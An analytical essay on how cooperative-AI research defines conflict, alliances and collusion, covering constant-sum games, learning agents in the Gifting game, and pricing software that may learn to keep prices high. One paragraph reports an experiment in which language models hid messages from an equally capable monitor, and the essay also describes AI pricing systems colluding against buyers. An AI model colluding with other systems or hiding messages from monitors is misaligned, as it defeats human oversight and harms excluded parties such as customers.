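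In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues point out that three players can't all have opposed interests. If one outcome is better for Anna than another, it would have to be worse for both Ben and Carol, who would then share a preference. They allow an exception for games that split into separate contests between pairs, such as two chess matches in the same room. This exception holds only if nobody can intervene in the other match. If Anna could help a player at the second board in return for help at her own, she and that player would have a common interest.

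Under the 2020 definition, dividing the pound is a mixed-motive game. Under the 2025 definition, it is a game of completely opposed objectives, so failed cooperation in it has no name. Hammond and colleagues left such games out because no agent can gain without an equal loss to one or more others. That is true of dividing the pound, but the whole loss can fall on Carol, so an alliance could benefit both Anna and Ben, and they can still fail to form it. In his 2023 talk, Hammond said that cooperation made less sense in constant-sum games for the population as a whole, but could occur in "smaller subpopulations". The published scheme includes these alliances only when they are unwanted.

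Any measure based on pairs of players also has problems with larger groups. When the total payoff is fixed, one player's gain equals the others' combined loss, so the more players there are, the less each of the others loses on average. If all players' payoffs have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of players. This is −1 for two players, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. Two members of a large group can therefore have almost unrelated interests in a game that the 2025 report would class as complete opposition.

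### Alliances that learning agents miss

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied whether AI agents could form such alliances. Three of them also co-wrote the 2020 agenda, which cites work on alliances as research on mixed motives.

An *alliance dilemma* is a social dilemma that two players face when we hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but greed or fear deters them. Greed deters a player who would gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear deters a player who would do worse by cooperating alone than if neither cooperated.

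To find out how common these dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two options and a constant total payoff. For each game, they tried 11 fixed strategies for one player, from always choosing the first option to never choosing it. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one of these strategies left the other two players in a dilemma. This shows that alliance dilemmas aren't confined to a few contrived examples. The figure is not an estimate of how often players would face a dilemma, because one strategy out of 11 was enough for a game to count.

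One of their games shows how the dilemma works. Three players, Anna, Ben and Carol, each choose heads or tails. If all three match, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The table shows what Anna and Ben get if Carol always chooses heads.

| | Ben: tails | Ben: heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: tails** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Anna: heads** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

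Anna and Ben do best as a pair if both choose tails, which leaves Carol with nothing. But heads is better for Anna unless she is certain that Ben will choose tails, and even then it is no worse. Simulated learners that gradually adjusted their choices to raise their own rewards settled on heads and got 1/3 each, unless they started out choosing tails.

Learning went even worse when the odd one out won everything. With Carol's choice fixed, Anna and Ben could have averaged 3/8 each by copying her three-quarters of the time. Instead, they tended towards never copying her, so Carol was the odd one out every time and they won nothing.

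Hughes and colleagues then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of those chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone discards everything, each gets 1/3. Two players who swap chips get 1/2 each, but each is tempted to accept a chip and give nothing back.

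The three agents, learning independently, didn't become reliable partners. They stopped giving chips, and all three tied. When the experimenters replaced one of them with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give, because it always got a chip in return.

The experimenters next let the agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own, and two matching offers formed a binding contract. Two agents with contracts learned to tie for first place and shut out a third that had none. When all three could make contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair. In the final version, contracts were not binding, but an agent that broke one incurred a penalty of 1. Alliances still formed, although the agents gave fewer chips than they did under binding contracts. The experimenters had to push the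 agents to make some contracts at random during training, because the agents would otherwise have learned never to make contracts before they learned to keep them.

Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips under contracts to economic output, but warn that the game is only a toy. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the payoffs always add up to 1 and contracts therefore created nothing for the group. They only shifted payoff from the excluded player, who lost 1/3, to the two allies, who each gained 1/6.

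### Two sellers and their buyers

The same problem arises outside constant-sum games. Suppose two sellers can both charge high prices or both charge low ones, with these gains in pounds.

| | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prices | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Low prices | 6 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

Low prices are inefficient if we count only the sellers, because both would do better with high ones. Sellers in a mixed-motive game who end up with low prices are in conflict by the formal definition in the 2025 report. If each gains by undercutting the other, their game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the two network users' game. Any measure calculated only from the sellers' payoffs gives the same result whether or not their prices harm anyone else.

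If we also count the buyers, low prices are efficient, since no alternative in the table is better for everyone. But high prices are efficient too, because moving to low prices would cost the sellers £4 each. The efficiency test therefore can't explain why most people would want the sellers to compete. One reason is that low prices produce £2 more in total. Another might be that the buyers are poorer than the sellers.

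A third party can even move a game from one end of the line to the other. Suppose a garage earns 2 from repairs whenever Anna and Ben crash in the driving game. The payoffs to Anna, Ben and the garage are then (1, 1, 0) if the drivers choose the same side and (0, 0, 2) if they don't. Including the garage turns a game of pure common interest into a constant-sum game. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that adding one player can turn any game into part of a zero-sum game. We would still want the drivers to avoid crashing, but because the 2025 scheme leaves out constant-sum games in which we want cooperation, it calls the crash miscoordination only if we leave out the garage.

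### When cooperation is unwanted

The 2025 report's first question, whether cooperation is wanted, applies to the sellers. If it isn't wanted, their agreement on high prices is collusion, however much they gain. Hammond and colleagues note that "collusion" usually refers to secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Their broader definition also covers AI systems that neither intend to collude nor exchange messages, as when each learns that high prices are profitable.

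Petrol stations in Germany may be an example of pricing software learning to collude. In 2017, many stations adopted software that adjusted their prices in response to competitors' prices and other data. According to a 2020 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two. They think this strongly suggests collusion. Better forecasts of demand could also raise margins, so the increase alone doesn't prove it. But if the software had learned not to undercut rivals, we would expect the larger increase in markets with two stations, because it is easier to avoid a price war with one competitor than with several.

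Agents can collude whether they share objectives or are rivals. Some methods for making AI safer use one system to check another, and they fail if the checker helps to hide faults. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, researchers asked language models to get hidden messages past an equally capable monitor. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent. The experiment shows that the models can collude when instructed to, but it does not show whether they tend to do so without instructions.

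The answer to the first question can reverse the remedy. Hammond and colleagues recommend giving agents in conflict better ways to trust each other and make credible commitments. For collusion, they discuss making cooperation harder, for example by allowing sellers to set prices only in coarse steps. A tool for making binding promises would help the two network users but harm the sellers' customers, even if both pairs had identical payoffs.

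Dafoe and colleagues include this problem in their agenda among the possible downsides of the field. Better cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, but it can harm people outside the group. They call this *exclusion*, and their examples include criminals who use online reputation systems to find trustworthy partners. They use *collusion* for cooperation that undermines useful competition, such as students who share answers in an exam.

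The agenda's planner perspective comes close to addressing whose welfare counts, but the researcher still has to decide who belongs to the population. Dafoe and colleagues say the problem of improving joint welfare is fairly well defined for any given "situation and set of agents", but the answer can depend heavily on which agents are in the set. For example, a planner for an association of sellers and a planner for a city would give the two sellers opposite advice.

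Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large increases in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial if many people share in them, so they don't think these harms count against the field as a whole. They argue that the direct gains from cooperation will often outweigh the harm to outsiders, that improvements in people's ability to coerce each other tend to cancel out, and that larger cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones.

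The first argument depends on the game. In Gifting, the allies' gains exactly equal the outsider's loss. If the two sellers learn to keep prices high, they gain £8 and the buyers lose £10. If the buyers learn to cooperate as well, they could pay the sellers £4.50 each to keep prices low. Each seller would then have £10.50 and the buyers would have £5, so everyone would be better off than with high prices, and the total would return to £26. But the buyers would still have less than the £14 they had when nobody could cooperate.

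### Why position can't settle the question

Including everyone affected in the game, as a defender of the spectrum might propose, doesn't settle whether cooperation is wanted. There is still good reason to include third parties. In the sellers' case, the buyers' opposed interests would then count too, and the sellers would look less like partners who are missing an opportunity.

Suppose the buyers gain £6 from low prices instead of £14, and everything else stays the same. The sellers still prefer high prices and the buyers still prefer low ones. The correlation between payoffs is still 1 for the two sellers and −1 for either seller and the buyers. But the total payoff is now £24 with high prices and £18 with low ones. Someone who judges by the total would want the sellers to compete if the buyers gain £14 but cooperate if the buyers gain £6, even though the rankings and correlations are the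 same in both cases.

A measure that adds up everyone's payoffs, such as Sourbut and colleagues' collective alignment, could distinguish the two cases. But adding payoffs assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone, which already partly answers the question of whose gains count. The result would also measure only how far the parties' interests agree, not whether two of them should be allowed to act together.

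The 2025 report is therefore right to treat whether cooperation is desirable as a separate question from how far interests agree. But its diagram oversimplifies the first question by applying it once to a whole group of agents, when the answer can depend on what they cooperate on. For example, the same two sellers might agree on a price, which would harm their buyers, and on a standard plug, which would help them.
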